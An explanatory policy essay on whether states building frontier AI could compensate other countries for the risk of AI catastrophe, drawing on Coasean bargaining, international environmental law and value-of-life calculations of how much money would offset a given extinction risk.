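# Compensating countries outside the AI race for the risk of AI catastrophe

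## The proposed exchange and the theory behind it

Most of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are based in the United States or China. Many researchers, and some heads of those companies, think the technology could cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. Such a catastrophe would also harm countries that had no part in building the technology. Compensation for AI risk is the idea that the states that gain from this work could compensate the others for the danger with money, access to the technology or promised shares of future profit. Economists first developed the theory behind it for smaller harms, such as factory smoke.

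A *developer state* is a state that hosts companies building the most advanced ("frontier") AI. A *non-developer state* is any other state that bears the risk, whether rich like Japan or poor like Malawi.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

The gains from AI collect in developer states partly because those states can tax AI companies. In the 2026 essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht points out that the profits of American AI companies add to the American tax base, and that American voters can decide to redistribute the revenue. If a worker in Ohio loses a job to AI, the US government could tax the company responsible, but Indonesia's government could not do the same for a worker in Jakarta.

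Access to the technology has also begun to depend on nationality. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of its Mythos model. According to Leicht, the first list included no firm or government outside the United States, and the US government intervened when Anthropic wanted to widen it. By late May a small group of American firms had a head start of about two months. The harms of AI cross borders more easily than access does. Criminals can use AI against victims in any country, and an exporter loses customers when a foreign rival automates first. Leicht therefore concludes that a country without frontier AI "may capture the risks while failing to reap the benefits".

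The risks he describes are economic and military, though, and he thinks they would remain even if the AI were perfectly safe. Extinction needs a separate argument. An AI system that escaped human control and killed everybody would kill people in Ghana as well as in California. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September 2026 that it faced a threat that "none can contain alone", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

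The claim that non-developer states miss out on AI's benefits is weaker than the claim that they share its danger. Leicht concedes that countries on the periphery would keep getting richer in absolute terms. *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a July estimate by the International Monetary Fund that AI could add about 4 per cent to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade under the right circumstances. Since a non-developer state does get some benefit, compensation would have to cover its net loss, which is the value it puts on the added danger minus whatever it gains from foreign AI.

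The type of catastrophe also matters a great deal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists four separately: loss of control over AI, misuse by malicious actors, war between great powers, and the lock-in of a bad political order such as a stable global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher think loss of control would probably end in extinction. Most outcomes of misuse or war would leave survivors who could claim damages, and there might be somebody left to pay them. Extinction would leave nobody to claim or pay, so any compensation for it has to come beforehand.

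The conflict of interest between developer states and outside countries also depends on the type of catastrophe. A lock-in could benefit a developer state's rulers at everyone else's expense. Extinction would kill the developer's own citizens too, so the two sides disagree about that risk mostly because the developer has far more to gain by taking it.

### Three different deals

"Paying other countries" over AI can mean several very different transactions. All of them involve a *side payment*, a transfer one party makes to change another's conduct or win its agreement.

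A developer state might pay other states not to build frontier AI so that it has fewer competitors. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describe how a lagging state may do better by cutting its own AI investment than by entering a risky race, if the leader credibly promises to share some of its windfall and some useful technology. The leader benefits from a pledge to stay out only if the other state might otherwise try to build frontier AI. As of January 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as pursuing frontier capabilities. A pledge from Malawi would not benefit the leader, because Malawi would be giving up nothing.

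Payments could also go to the developer state in return for *restraint*: slower work, more safety effort, or a decision not to build some system at all. These payments would lower the buyer's risk by changing the leading project itself.

In an *acquiescence* deal, a developer state pays non-developer states to stop opposing its AI development, which it continues. The recipient might support the payer in UN votes, keep selling it chip-making machinery, or drop a threat of sanctions. The risk of catastrophe does not change, and the recipient is richer for as long as no catastrophe occurs.

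### The usual reasons for sharing AI's benefits

Many proposals already exist for spreading the gains from AI across borders, under the name *benefit sharing*. Dennis and colleagues define this as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits, and find that its advocates usually cite one or more of three motivations.

One is development. AI's profits and services could speed up growth in low- and middle-income countries and reduce the harm where automation destroys jobs, including in the labour-intensive industries many of those countries rely on. Another is technological self-determination, meaning a nation's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology as it sees fit, without depending on systems that foreigners control. Dennis and colleagues say one could call both altruistic.

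The remaining motivation Dennis and colleagues give is geopolitical, and here benefit sharing starts to resemble a purchase. A developer state could make access to AI conditional on joining a safety agreement, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme promoted peaceful nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. It could share defensive tools, such as software against cyberattacks, because attacks spread, and share gains so that others feel less need to race. It could also promise benefits, "either implicitly or explicitly", in exchange for diplomatic support on AI and other matters. Dennis and colleagues also raise the possibility that, if the United States became dominant in AI, it could share limited benefits with rival states to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests will survive. Both this reassurance and the exchange for diplomatic support come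 close to buying acquiescence.

Still, none of these motivations is to compensate the recipient for a danger that the payer imposes on it. Barnett and Scher come closer in their "US National Project" scenario, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide. They write that the United States shares benefits in this scenario "to placate other nations", whereas under an agreed global halt states would share as more equal participants. Elsewhere in the agenda, they list a credible guarantee of benefit sharing as one non-violent way such a project might win and use a decisive strategic advantage.

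These are passing remarks in a catalogue of about 400 research questions. Barnett and Scher oppose the project and rate its risks of loss of control, war and bad lock-in as high. But the remarks show that people who study extinction risk have thought of payment as a way to quiet objections to a dangerous project without making it any safer.

### Whether any state has asked for payment

Going by press coverage, no state appears to have asked for compensation for AI risk at either of two obvious occasions in 2026. The first was the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, where every member state had a seat. The second was a Security Council ministerial briefing on 23 September, which was the Council's first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*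 (2026).

Non-developer states did ask for a say and a share. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", as The Straits Times reported. The nearest thing to a claim for compensation came in the General Assembly that same week, when Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired its debate, said that many delegations had asked who bears the risks of AI and who is accountable when harm occurs. Questions about accountability could lead to a demand for payment, but Rahman was summarizing them and made no demand.

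Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants in Geneva stressed adaptive rules, technological cooperation, human rights and a narrower digital divide. The consultations before that meeting drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, gave a likely reason in an interview that allAfrica carried, saying that developing countries fear falling so far behind that they can never catch up.

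The absence of a request from news reports is weak evidence that no one made it, because 128 delegations mentioned AI in their Assembly speeches and journalists quoted only a handful. Still, the pattern is suggestive. Governments are asking for roughly the goods a developer state could use to pay them, and they base their case on fairness and development.

Press accounts of the Council briefing also did not report an offer from the other side. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the United States opposed a global regulatory body and China asked for stronger regulatory frameworks. President Trump has dismissed AI risks as a "hoax", and a government that takes that view will not readily pay compensation for them, at least not if the payment is described that way.

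### Coase's argument

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that private agreements can sometimes resolve harms that others thought required regulation or a tax. If a factory's smoke bothers its neighbour, the factory can pay the neighbour to accept the smoke, or the neighbour can pay the factory to reduce it. Krier, a policy researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, gives the standard reading in the essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*: where bargaining is cheap and easy, some pollution may continue, but both sides end up better off than under a total ban or no limits at all.

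The Coase theorem has two parts. First, the parties will settle on the arrangement with the largest joint value, because under any other they could still gain by renegotiating. Second, they will reach that arrangement regardless of who holds the *entitlement*, the starting right over which they bargain. Who pays whom depends on whether the factory starts with a right to smoke or the neighbour starts with a right to clean air, but the amount of smoke is the same either way.

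The example below applies this to AI, using invented numbers and two states, a developer and a non-developer (the outsider). The developer can run a fast project or a slower, more careful one. Companies do present this as a real choice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Security Council that his company would "slow down as much as necessary", according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. Each number is the amount of money a state would consider equal to its gain or loss, including the risk of catastrophe, so the developer's figure already accounts for the danger to its own people.

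| | Developer | Outsider | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast project | +100 | −60 | 40 |
| Slow project | +70 | −10 | 60 |
| No project | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that the developer has the right to build as it likes. Without a deal, it picks the fast project. Slowing down would cost it 30 and reduce the outsider's loss by 50, so any payment from the outsider between 30 and 50 makes both better off. If they agree on the midpoint, 40, the developer builds the slow project and ends with 110, while the outsider ends with −50.

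If the outsider instead has the right to be free of the risk, the project cannot go ahead without its consent. The outsider would want at least 60 to consent to the fast project. This is its *minimum compensation*, the smallest transfer that leaves it no worse off than without the risk. For the slow project, it would want at least 10. The fast project would bring the developer 30 more than the slow one but require it to pay at least 50 more, so the developer buys consent to the slow one. If they split the gains evenly, the developer pays the outsider 40, the same amount as before but in the opposite direction, and each side ends with 30.

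The project is slow whichever side holds the right, but the right is very valuable to its holder. The outsider finishes 80 better off with it than without it.

On these numbers, both sides do better by agreeing on the slow project than by trading money for consent to the fast one. Suppose the outsider holds the right and sells its consent to the fast project for 80. Each side then ends with 20, which is better than no project, and the outsider is more than fully compensated. But if the outsider gave back 40 of its 80 in return for the slow project, each would end with 30. If two states did settle for the fast project, something presumably kept them from bargaining further. Perhaps the outsider could not check the developer's speed, or competition from a rival made the developer unwilling to slow down.

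Under the theorem, bargaining does not always lead to caution. If the slow project brought the developer only 40, the joint totals would be 40 for fast and 30 for slow, and the parties would agree on the fast project. They would agree on the slow one when the developer loses less by slowing down than everybody else gains. Each additional outsider that would lose more from the fast project than from the slow one strengthens the case for restraint, because it adds to the harm avoided without adding to the developer's loss, although bargaining among many parties creates its own problems.

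### What the argument needs

The parties need clear entitlements, cheap bargaining, known values and enforceable contracts. States bargaining over AI are short of all four.

Nobody has settled whether a state has a right to develop frontier AI regardless of the danger to others, or whether others have a right to be free of that danger. Krier calls the starting allocation of rights a constitutional choice, which the parties cannot make by agreement because their agreements already assume it. He adds that this choice can affect the outcome as well as who pays, because wealth limits what people can pay. A poor farmer may sell a rich factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now. In the example of the fast and slow projects, an outsider with only 20 to spend cannot pay the developer's minimum of 30. The fast project then goes ahead if the developer starts with the right, and the slow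 one if the outsider does.

In Krier's account, bargaining costs include the effort of finding out whom a harm affects, negotiating with them and enforcing any agreement. Two governments might manage this, but it would be harder for some 190.

The two sides need not agree about the danger. A developer that thinks the risk is imaginary can still pay an outsider that believes in it, as long as the developer expects the outsider to refuse otherwise. The developer does need a rough idea of the lowest payment the outsider would accept, which the outsider has an incentive to exaggerate. Even an honest outsider would struggle to name a figure, because there are no agreed odds of a catastrophe. Bengio told UN News that science currently cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

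Enforcement is the hardest requirement to meet. When a company in one of Krier's examples refuses to pay what it agreed to, a court makes it pay. No court has that power over states, and Krier cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that those who hold political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it in the future. An AI system that seized control would also remove the governments that uphold every entitlement, so countries could lose their right to compensation in the catastrophe it was meant to cover.

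Krier would not extend his argument for bargaining to extinction. He writes that bargaining can price diesel fumes or a blocked view, but that a discovery that let a single actor threaten civilisation "is not an externality to be bargained over", and that the state should forbid such acts. His main example is a malicious actor with a pathogen, who would never negotiate. A state developing AI is different because it wants things from other countries and can trade for them. Prohibition is also harder to apply to states, because no authority above the United States and China could forbid them to build something, as a government can with its own citizens.

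## Who would pay whom, and what a state's refusal is worth

Who pays whom depends on whether developer states have a right to impose the risk or exposed states have a right to refuse it, and no court can reliably settle that question between states. The UN's main court can rule on a dispute only when the states involved accept its authority, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. If a state ignores a ruling, enforcement falls to the Security Council, where both countries have a veto. An exposed state may therefore have to bargain as if it had no legal claim against a developer state, even when its claim is good.

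### The legal case for the exposed state

The claim goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, so that fumes cause serious injury in another state, provided the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. Later judgments widened this into a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment of other states. The duty is part of customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding, so it binds every state without a treaty.

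In July 2025 the UN's International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied the duty to climate change in an advisory opinion. The Court held that the duty covers worldwide processes with many causes, rejecting some governments' argument that it covered only direct damage across a border, like the fumes from Trail. It also held that the duty applies before any harm has occurred, that states must take more care when the harm is more probable or more serious, and that a state can breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies. Much of this fits frontier AI, which private companies build and which could do enormous harm but has not yet caused a catastrophe.

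*A landmark climate verdict*, a summary of the opinion by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, says that states owe the duty to the international community as a whole. In principle, a state such as Malawi could therefore complain without showing that it was especially exposed. But the opinion is not binding. Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes it as authoritative guidance, and the Court did not decide whether any particular state had broken the law.

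Applying the duty to AI requires a further argument, because the climate opinion concerns the environment. Contributors to Just Security, an online forum on law and security, say that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow the development of AI agents on their territory. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a stronger claim in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that states already have an obligation to regulate the extinction risk from AI.

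Druzin and colleagues combine the precautionary principle with human rights law. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The principle began in environmental law, but they think it also applies to AI because treaties on chemicals and biotechnology already use it. Human rights law requires states to protect life against foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that a state can be responsible for significant environmental damage to people abroad if the cause is in its territory. Druzin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an AI project.

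The claim that developer states have a duty of care over AI is weakest on scientific certainty. The ICJ set a strict standard of care for the climate partly because it considered that risk "indisputably established", and there is no such agreement about AI. Druzin and colleagues answer that waiting for proof could be fatal, and note that small island states made the same plea in the climate talks of the early 1990s. But this argument relies on the precautionary principle, whose legal force is disputed. They acknowledge that in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel could find no authoritative ruling that made it a general rule of international law. Some lawyers also think the principle permits states to regulate uncertain risks but doesn't oblige them to. The duty of care claim is plausible, but no government could count on winning with it.

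Even if the exposed state won its case, it would not gain a right to be free of the risk. The duty is *due diligence*, which means that a state must take all reasonable steps to prevent harm but does not break the law merely because harm occurs. In the earlier example, the developer gains 100 and the outsider loses 60 if the project is fast, while the developer gains 70 and the outsider loses 10 if it is slow. If a court regarded the slow project as careful enough and the fast one as careless, the developer would have to build the slow one but would owe nothing for the outsider's remaining loss of 10.

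The law on payment is weaker still. The International Court of Justice declined to apply the "polluter pays" principle to climate change, because states have not accepted it as directly binding between them without a treaty. A state that wants reparation must also prove that a wrongful act caused its damage, which it cannot do while the catastrophe is only a risk. And a developer state that took due care but caused a disaster anyway might owe nothing, since the law of state responsibility deals with wrongful acts. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, began work on that gap in 1978 and had produced draft principles for sharing such losses by 2006, according to a UN account of its work.

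National courts offer little more. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that debates on AI liability mostly concern rules that apply within one country, though no single state could remedy a catastrophic harm. Cross-border claims are difficult even when the harm is small. When ChatGPT falsely linked an Australian mayor to a foreign bribery scandal, he considered suing OpenAI, but it was unclear which country's courts would hear the case and which country's laws would apply.

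### Why victims often pay

In practice the exposed country often pays the polluter. The economist d'Arge (1975), in *On the Economics of Transnational Environmental Externalities*, expected this to be the usual result when pollution flows in one direction between countries, because nobody can force a sovereign state to pay for damage. He imagined two equal countries on a river. The upstream country dumps waste heat into the water instead of building cooling towers, which would take 10 per cent of its resources. The downstream country must then build its own, which take 8 per cent. Dumping uses fewer resources in total, so it is efficient if stopping the heat is the only remedy. But the downstream country bears the whole loss, and d'Arge thought it would be compensated only if it could threaten its neighbour or if its neighbour was generous.

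French potash mines released salt into the Rhine, and the Netherlands, which lies downstream, agreed by treaty to pay part of the cost of holding the salt back. When the two governments later disagreed about the accounts, arbitrators did not accept "polluter pays" as a general rule between states. The International Court of Justice cited their decision when it set the principle aside in 2025.

Acid rain has the same structure. *The Acid Rain Differential Game* (Mäler and de Zeeuw, 1998) models countries whose sulphur emissions partly fall on their neighbours. Above a critical load, sulphur uses up the soil's ability to neutralise acid and eventually destroys the soil. Each country weighs the cost of cutting emissions against damage to its own soil, so the outcome depends on whether countries cooperate. Cooperation can benefit the region as a whole but leave some countries worse off. A country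 whose sulphur mostly blows abroad may spend more on cuts than it gains from them, and would then have no reason to join unless the countries downwind paid it.

d'Arge also showed with numbers how such a bargain can fail to start. Pollution costs the downstream country 10. If the upstream country spends 4 on controls, the damage falls to 2. The downstream country would therefore pay up to 8 for controls, and the upstream country would accept anything above 4. But the upstream country does not know the true damage. It thinks the controls would probably save its neighbour only 2, with a one-in-five chance that they would save 10, which averages 3.6. It expects an offer below its costs, so it sees no point in opening talks, and the downstream country has to make the first approach. A developer state whose government dismisses AI risk is in much the same position, because it will not expect anyone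 to offer much for avoiding a danger it considers imaginary.

### What a poor state can pay and what it can demand

A victim can't offer more than it can afford, so who holds the right at the start can change what gets built as well as who pays. This effect is greatest when the harm is large compared with the victim's wealth.

Economists distinguish *willingness to pay*, the most that somebody would give to avoid a harm, from *willingness to accept*, the least they would take to put up with it. For a minor nuisance, the two amounts are usually close. A household might pay $50 a year to get rid of a bad smell and accept $55 to live with it. For a risk of death, the amounts can be very far apart, because people cannot pay more than they own or can borrow but can refuse an offer of any size.

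A state's wealth likewise limits what it can pay, but not what it can demand. The outsider with only 20 to spend could not buy the slow project, but if it had the right to refuse, it could hold out for 60. A poor government that urgently needs cash may still settle for less than a rich one would.

d'Arge reached a similar conclusion in a general model of two countries, one of which consumes a good that harms the other. If bargaining costs nothing, the countries reach an efficient outcome whether or not the harmful country is liable. But it is a different outcome in each case, because the rule changes how wealthy each country is. When the rule guarantees that the victim ends up better off, the two settle on less of the harmful good. Both outcomes are efficient in the economist's sense that neither country could do better without the other doing worse, so efficiency alone cannot settle which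 rule states should adopt.

For AI, a victim-pays arrangement would therefore produce only as much caution as outsiders could afford. Japan might be able to pay for some, but Malawi could pay for almost none, so the danger to its roughly 20 million people would have very little effect on how fast anyone built AI.

### The range of possible payments

For the fast project alone, let G be the developer's gain, H the outsider's harm and P the payment. Suppose first that the project needs the outsider's consent. If the two fail to agree, nobody builds anything and both end with 0. If they agree, the developer ends with G − P and the outsider with P − H. Neither will accept less than 0, so the payment must be between H and G, here 60 and 100. Any payment in that range fully compensates the outsider.

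Now suppose that the developer can build without consent. The outsider's *leverage*, L, is the loss it can impose on the developer by refusing. Without a deal, the developer builds anyway and ends with G − L, while the outsider ends with −H. If the outsider consents in exchange for a payment P, the developer ends with G − P and the outsider with P − H. The developer will pay up to L, and the outsider will take anything above 0, because it suffers H either way. The payment therefore lies between 0 and L.

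Neither of those limits depends on how much harm the outsider faces. An outsider with leverage of 15 can get at most 15 for its silence, whether the project harms it by 60 or by 600. If the two sides split the difference, it gets 7.5, an eighth of the harm of 60 in the example. A price for silence therefore need not compensate the state for its harm, even if both sides bargain freely and prefer the deal to no deal. The developer could truthfully say that the outsider had agreed, but the agreement would show only that the outsider preferred a small payment to none.

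The outsider would do better to use its leverage to get the slow project. It could threaten to impose the cost of 15 only if the developer builds fast. The developer would still build fast, because it would get 85 from the fast project and 70 from the slow one. To make it switch, the outsider would also have to pay it 15 in cash. The outsider would then end with −25, made up of the remaining harm of 10 and the payment of 15, compared with −45 at best if it sells its silence. But an outsider that doesn't have the cash sells its silence instead.

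The results change if the outsider has more leverage. The table gives the best result it could reach in each kind of deal, assuming it can use its leverage against either project and pushes the developer to the worst terms the developer would accept.

| Leverage | Silence about the fast project | Agreement on the slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −45 | −25, after paying 15 |
| 30 | −30 | −10, with no payment |
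| 40 | −20 | 0, after receiving 10 |
| 60 | 0 | +20, after receiving 30 |

The slow project is better for the outsider by 20 in every row, because it is worth 20 more to the two states together. With leverage of 40, the outsider could in principle get full compensation through restraint, but it would need leverage of 60 to get full compensation for staying silent about the fast project. Real bargains would probably fall below these figures, since the developer will try to keep part of the gain. If leverage rose above 100, the developer would lose money by building against the outsider's wishes. The outsider would then have a veto in practice, and the payment for the fast project would have to cover the outsider's harm, just as if the outsider had a legal right to refuse.

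### Where leverage comes from

A state's leverage depends on how easily the developer could manage without it. The Netherlands has a lot because a Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan does because its factories make most of those chips. States in the Gulf can offer land and power for data centres, although a developer can usually find another host. The European Union and India can tax or restrict the sale of AI services in their large markets. Every state has a vote in the UN General Assembly, which gives a poor state some influence but would rarely harm a developer much.

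Payment for these things may be indirect. In a footnote about pollution disputes, d'Arge observes that governments often compensate each other with trade preferences, military gifts, promised UN votes or aid that has no apparent connection to the dispute. A developer state could get other countries to accept its AI development in the same way, without mentioning the risk.

A state's leverage over AI developers has little to do with how much risk it faces. A developer buying states' silence would have good reason to pay the Netherlands and hardly any to pay Malawi, although both face the same risk of extinction. The states with the most leverage are often already rich. Their leverage may also be temporary, because a developer may need them less as its AI becomes more capable.

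### Whether payment invites threats

If developer states pay for silence, other states may start threatening them to get paid. How serious this is depends on what a state would do if no payment were offered.

The outsider usually loses something by refusing to cooperate. Suppose that refusing to sell chip-making machinery would lose it 5 in trade, and that the developer would build just as fast without the machinery. Refusing would take the outsider from −60 to −65, so the developer has reason to think the threat is a bluff, although a state that expects to bargain again might accept the loss to show that it carries out its threats. Suppose instead that withholding the machinery would slow the project enough to reduce the harm to the outsider by 8. The outsider would then be 3 better off by refusing, so it would refuse even if nobody ever paid it. The lowest price for its cooperation rises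 from 0 to 3, and asking for that much is not extortion, because the outsider would be giving up real protection by selling.

The objection has more force against states that have leverage and little fear of AI. Since the price of silence does not depend on harm, a government that thinks the danger is imaginary can charge as much as one that is terrified. Others would see this and look for new ways to obstruct. d'Arge noted a related problem in pollution talks, where a country may seek better terms by pretending not to want to cooperate. A developer could remove much of the temptation by paying every exposed state a fixed sum per inhabitant, regardless of how much trouble it could cause. But most of that money would go to states with no leverage, and a developer that only wants silence has no reason to pay them.

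A legal right to refuse would reduce the need for threats, because an outsider could get compensation by withholding its consent. But it would not make anyone honest about the size of the harm, and it would put the uncertainty on the developer. As d'Arge points out, a victim that pays a polluter has to estimate only the polluter's cost of controls, whereas a liable polluter has to estimate both the victim's damage and the victim's cost of protecting itself.

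If the developer is paid to slow down, one that already intends to build slowly could announce a fast project and collect 30 or more for changing its plans. Outsiders could easily be fooled, since they cannot see what the developer would have done without the payment. The developer would also have a reason to hide its own fears. When economists applied Mäler's ideas on acid rain to Finland, Russia and Estonia, they found that the higher the value Estonia placed on the damage to itself, the smaller the payment it received. By the same logic, a developer state that admits it is afraid of losing control of AI weakens its case for a large payment.

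Payments for restraint might also attract new developers. Few states could afford to start a frontier project merely to be paid for stopping it, but countries whose companies are already trying to reach the frontier, such as France or the United Arab Emirates, could plausibly speed up. d'Arge warned of a similar long-run problem with pollution. If firms can move between countries, he concluded, industry will end up in the wrong places whether victims pay polluters or polluters compensate victims, unless states add other controls, such as limits on where firms can locate. Full compensation can cause this by removing victims' reason to avoid the pollution. That hardly matters for extinction, which no country can avoid by moving out of reach. Payments to polluters cause it by making pollution more profitable, and this problem carries over to AI. If outsiders pay for restraint, frontier development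 becomes a better investment, and more states and companies will want to take it up unless the deal also prevents new projects from starting.

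## How much compensation a given risk would require

American regulators put a price on small risks of death using the *value of a statistical life*, which is the money people require to accept a small added risk of dying, divided by that risk. If 10,000 workers each accept a one-in-10,000 chance of dying for an extra $1,000 in pay, the group accepts $10 million for one expected death. Many estimates come from comparing the pay in dangerous jobs with the pay in safe ones.

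Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies this price to AI. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so a 1 per cent risk of death comes to $100,000 per American, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. The sum is so large because it covers all of a person's remaining years. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years of consumption. A typical 40-year-old might have 40 years left, which makes each year of life worth about four and a half years of consumption.

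Jones, an economist at Stanford, studied how much the United States should spend on lowering the risk, rather than how much people would want for accepting it. For a 1 per cent risk, the two amounts are close. But multiplying the $10 million by larger risks soon gives implausible answers. It implies that people would accept certain death for $10 million, which hardly anyone would.

### The compensation formula

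For larger risks, the comparison has to be between whole lives. Let p be the probability that a catastrophe kills everyone, and count death as zero. A transfer is exactly enough when

(1 − p) × lifetime utility with the transfer = lifetime utility without the risk.

*Utility* is the economist's measure of how good a life is for the person living it. Compensation is useless to its recipients if the catastrophe happens, so it has to improve their lives enough if they survive to make up for the chance of losing everything.

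Calculating the compensation requires an assumption about how much good extra money does. Suppose a year of life has a utility of 5.5 − 1/c, where c is consumption and the average American now has c = 1. This is a standard form in which each extra dollar matters less as people get richer. At c = 1, a year of life has a utility of 4.5, and a little extra consumption adds utility at a rate of 1 per unit, so a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption, as in Jones's figures. Suppose also that the catastrophe happens either at once or never, and that survivors live as long as they would have anyway. The number of years left then cancels out of both sides.

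For a 10 per cent risk, 0.9 × (5.5 − 1/c) has to equal 4.5. The bracket must therefore equal 5, so c is 2. The person's consumption has to double for the rest of their life.

| Risk of extinction | Permanent rise in consumption needed | Extra per year for an average American | Rise needed with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | $2,700 | 5% |
| 5% | 31% | $17,000 | 27% |
| 10% | 100% | $56,000 | 65% |
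| 15% | 386% | $216,000 | 121% |
| 18% | 8,100% | $4.5 million | 169% |
| 20% | no sum is enough | no sum is enough | 208% |

For a 1 per cent risk, compensation of $2,700 a year for 40 years adds up to about $107,000, close to Jones's figure. Above 1 per cent, the compensation required rises much faster than the risk, and a risk ten times as large requires about 21 times as much.

No amount of money can compensate a person for a risk of catastrophe above about 18 per cent. Unlimited wealth would raise yearly utility from 4.5 to just under 5.5, a gain of at most 1, while a catastrophe would also take away the original 4.5. The highest risk that money could offset is therefore 1 − 4.5/5.5, or 18.2 per cent.

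The formula also shows how much willingness to pay and willingness to accept can differ. The same person would give up at most 31 per cent of their consumption to eliminate a 10 per cent risk, but would want an extra 100 per cent to accept it.

The last column of the table uses logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption does the same amount of good, however rich the person is, so there is no ceiling. A 90-fold rise in consumption would compensate for a 50 per cent chance of extinction.

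Whether the ceiling exists therefore depends on how much good extreme wealth does. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) prefer a form with a ceiling because most estimates of people's aversion to risk point that way. But those estimates come from everyday decisions about things like work and saving, and nobody has observed how people with a thousand times the average American's consumption feel about dying. The ceiling's height is also uncertain. If the benefit of extra money falls off one step faster (1/c² in place of 1/c), and a year of life is still worth 4.5 years of consumption, the ceiling drops to 10 per cent. The price of a 1 per cent risk is about the same in all these versions, so it is much more reliable than the price of a 10 per cent risk.

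### How much risk AI's benefits could pay for

If AI makes the survivors richer, that gain covers part of the compensation. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction that a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. It assumes that everybody shares in the growth, and that consumption grows by 10 per cent a year with AI, compared with 2 per cent without it.

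With nearly logarithmic utility, the society should accept a risk of up to 35 per cent. That cutoff drops to 4.9 per cent with the type of utility used in the table's main column, and to 1.9 per cent if the benefit of extra consumption falls off one step faster. Even if AI delivered infinite consumption overnight, the 4.9 per cent cutoff would rise only to 7.1 per cent.

That 7.1 per cent is well below the ceiling of 18 per cent for two reasons. Jones values a year of life at six years of consumption instead of 4.5, which on its own would lower the ceiling to 14 per cent. He also assumes that people would get steadily richer without AI, which gives them more to lose and roughly halves the ceiling.

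If growth in a developer state rose to 10 per cent, its citizens could reasonably accept a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe, but people in a country that got none of the extra growth would face the same risk.

Better medicine can raise the acceptable risk more than any amount of money. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, Jones's cutoff would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does. In the simple formula above, a treatment that lengthened everyone's remaining life by a tenth would make up for a 9 per cent risk. Making up for the same risk with money alone would require an 80 per cent rise in consumption. The 18 per cent ceiling therefore applies only to compensation in money, and a country might accept a larger risk in return for longer lives.

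Growiec and Prettner report far less tolerance for risk. In their main case, the largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28 per cent, even though AI raises growth to 30 per cent a year. This limit rises to 45 per cent with logarithmic utility. With the same utility curvature as in the table's main column, it falls to about 0.001 per cent, thousands of times lower than Jones's cutoffs.

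Most of that gap comes from an assumption about the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the consumption level a person needs to survive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption in their main case and about 47,000 years in their most cautious one. The value of life that US agencies use implies four to six years. Growiec and Prettner show how sensitive the answer is to the curvature of the utility function. But Jones's cutoffs are a better guide to what people would accept, because he fits his model to the value of life that governments use.

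### Whether poorer countries would accept more risk

Jones also argues that poor people should be more willing to gamble on AI, since extra money does more for them. The formula makes this effect look enormous. In a country where people consume a quarter as much as Americans, or about $14,000 a year, yearly utility is 5.5 − 4 = 1.5. Unlimited wealth could raise it almost to 5.5, so the ceiling on acceptable risk is 73 per cent. Compensation for a 1 per cent risk would be only about $50 per person per year, so a developer state could buy such a country's consent very cheaply.

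But the same numbers make a year of life in that country worth less than five months of consumption. A year of life must be worth at least a year's consumption, as Jones notes in discussing the value of life, because people have to be alive to consume anything. Below about $10,000 a year, utility becomes negative, which would mean that billions of people would be better off dead. The formula fits average Americans because the 5.5 was chosen to fit them, and it needs a different number for everyone else.

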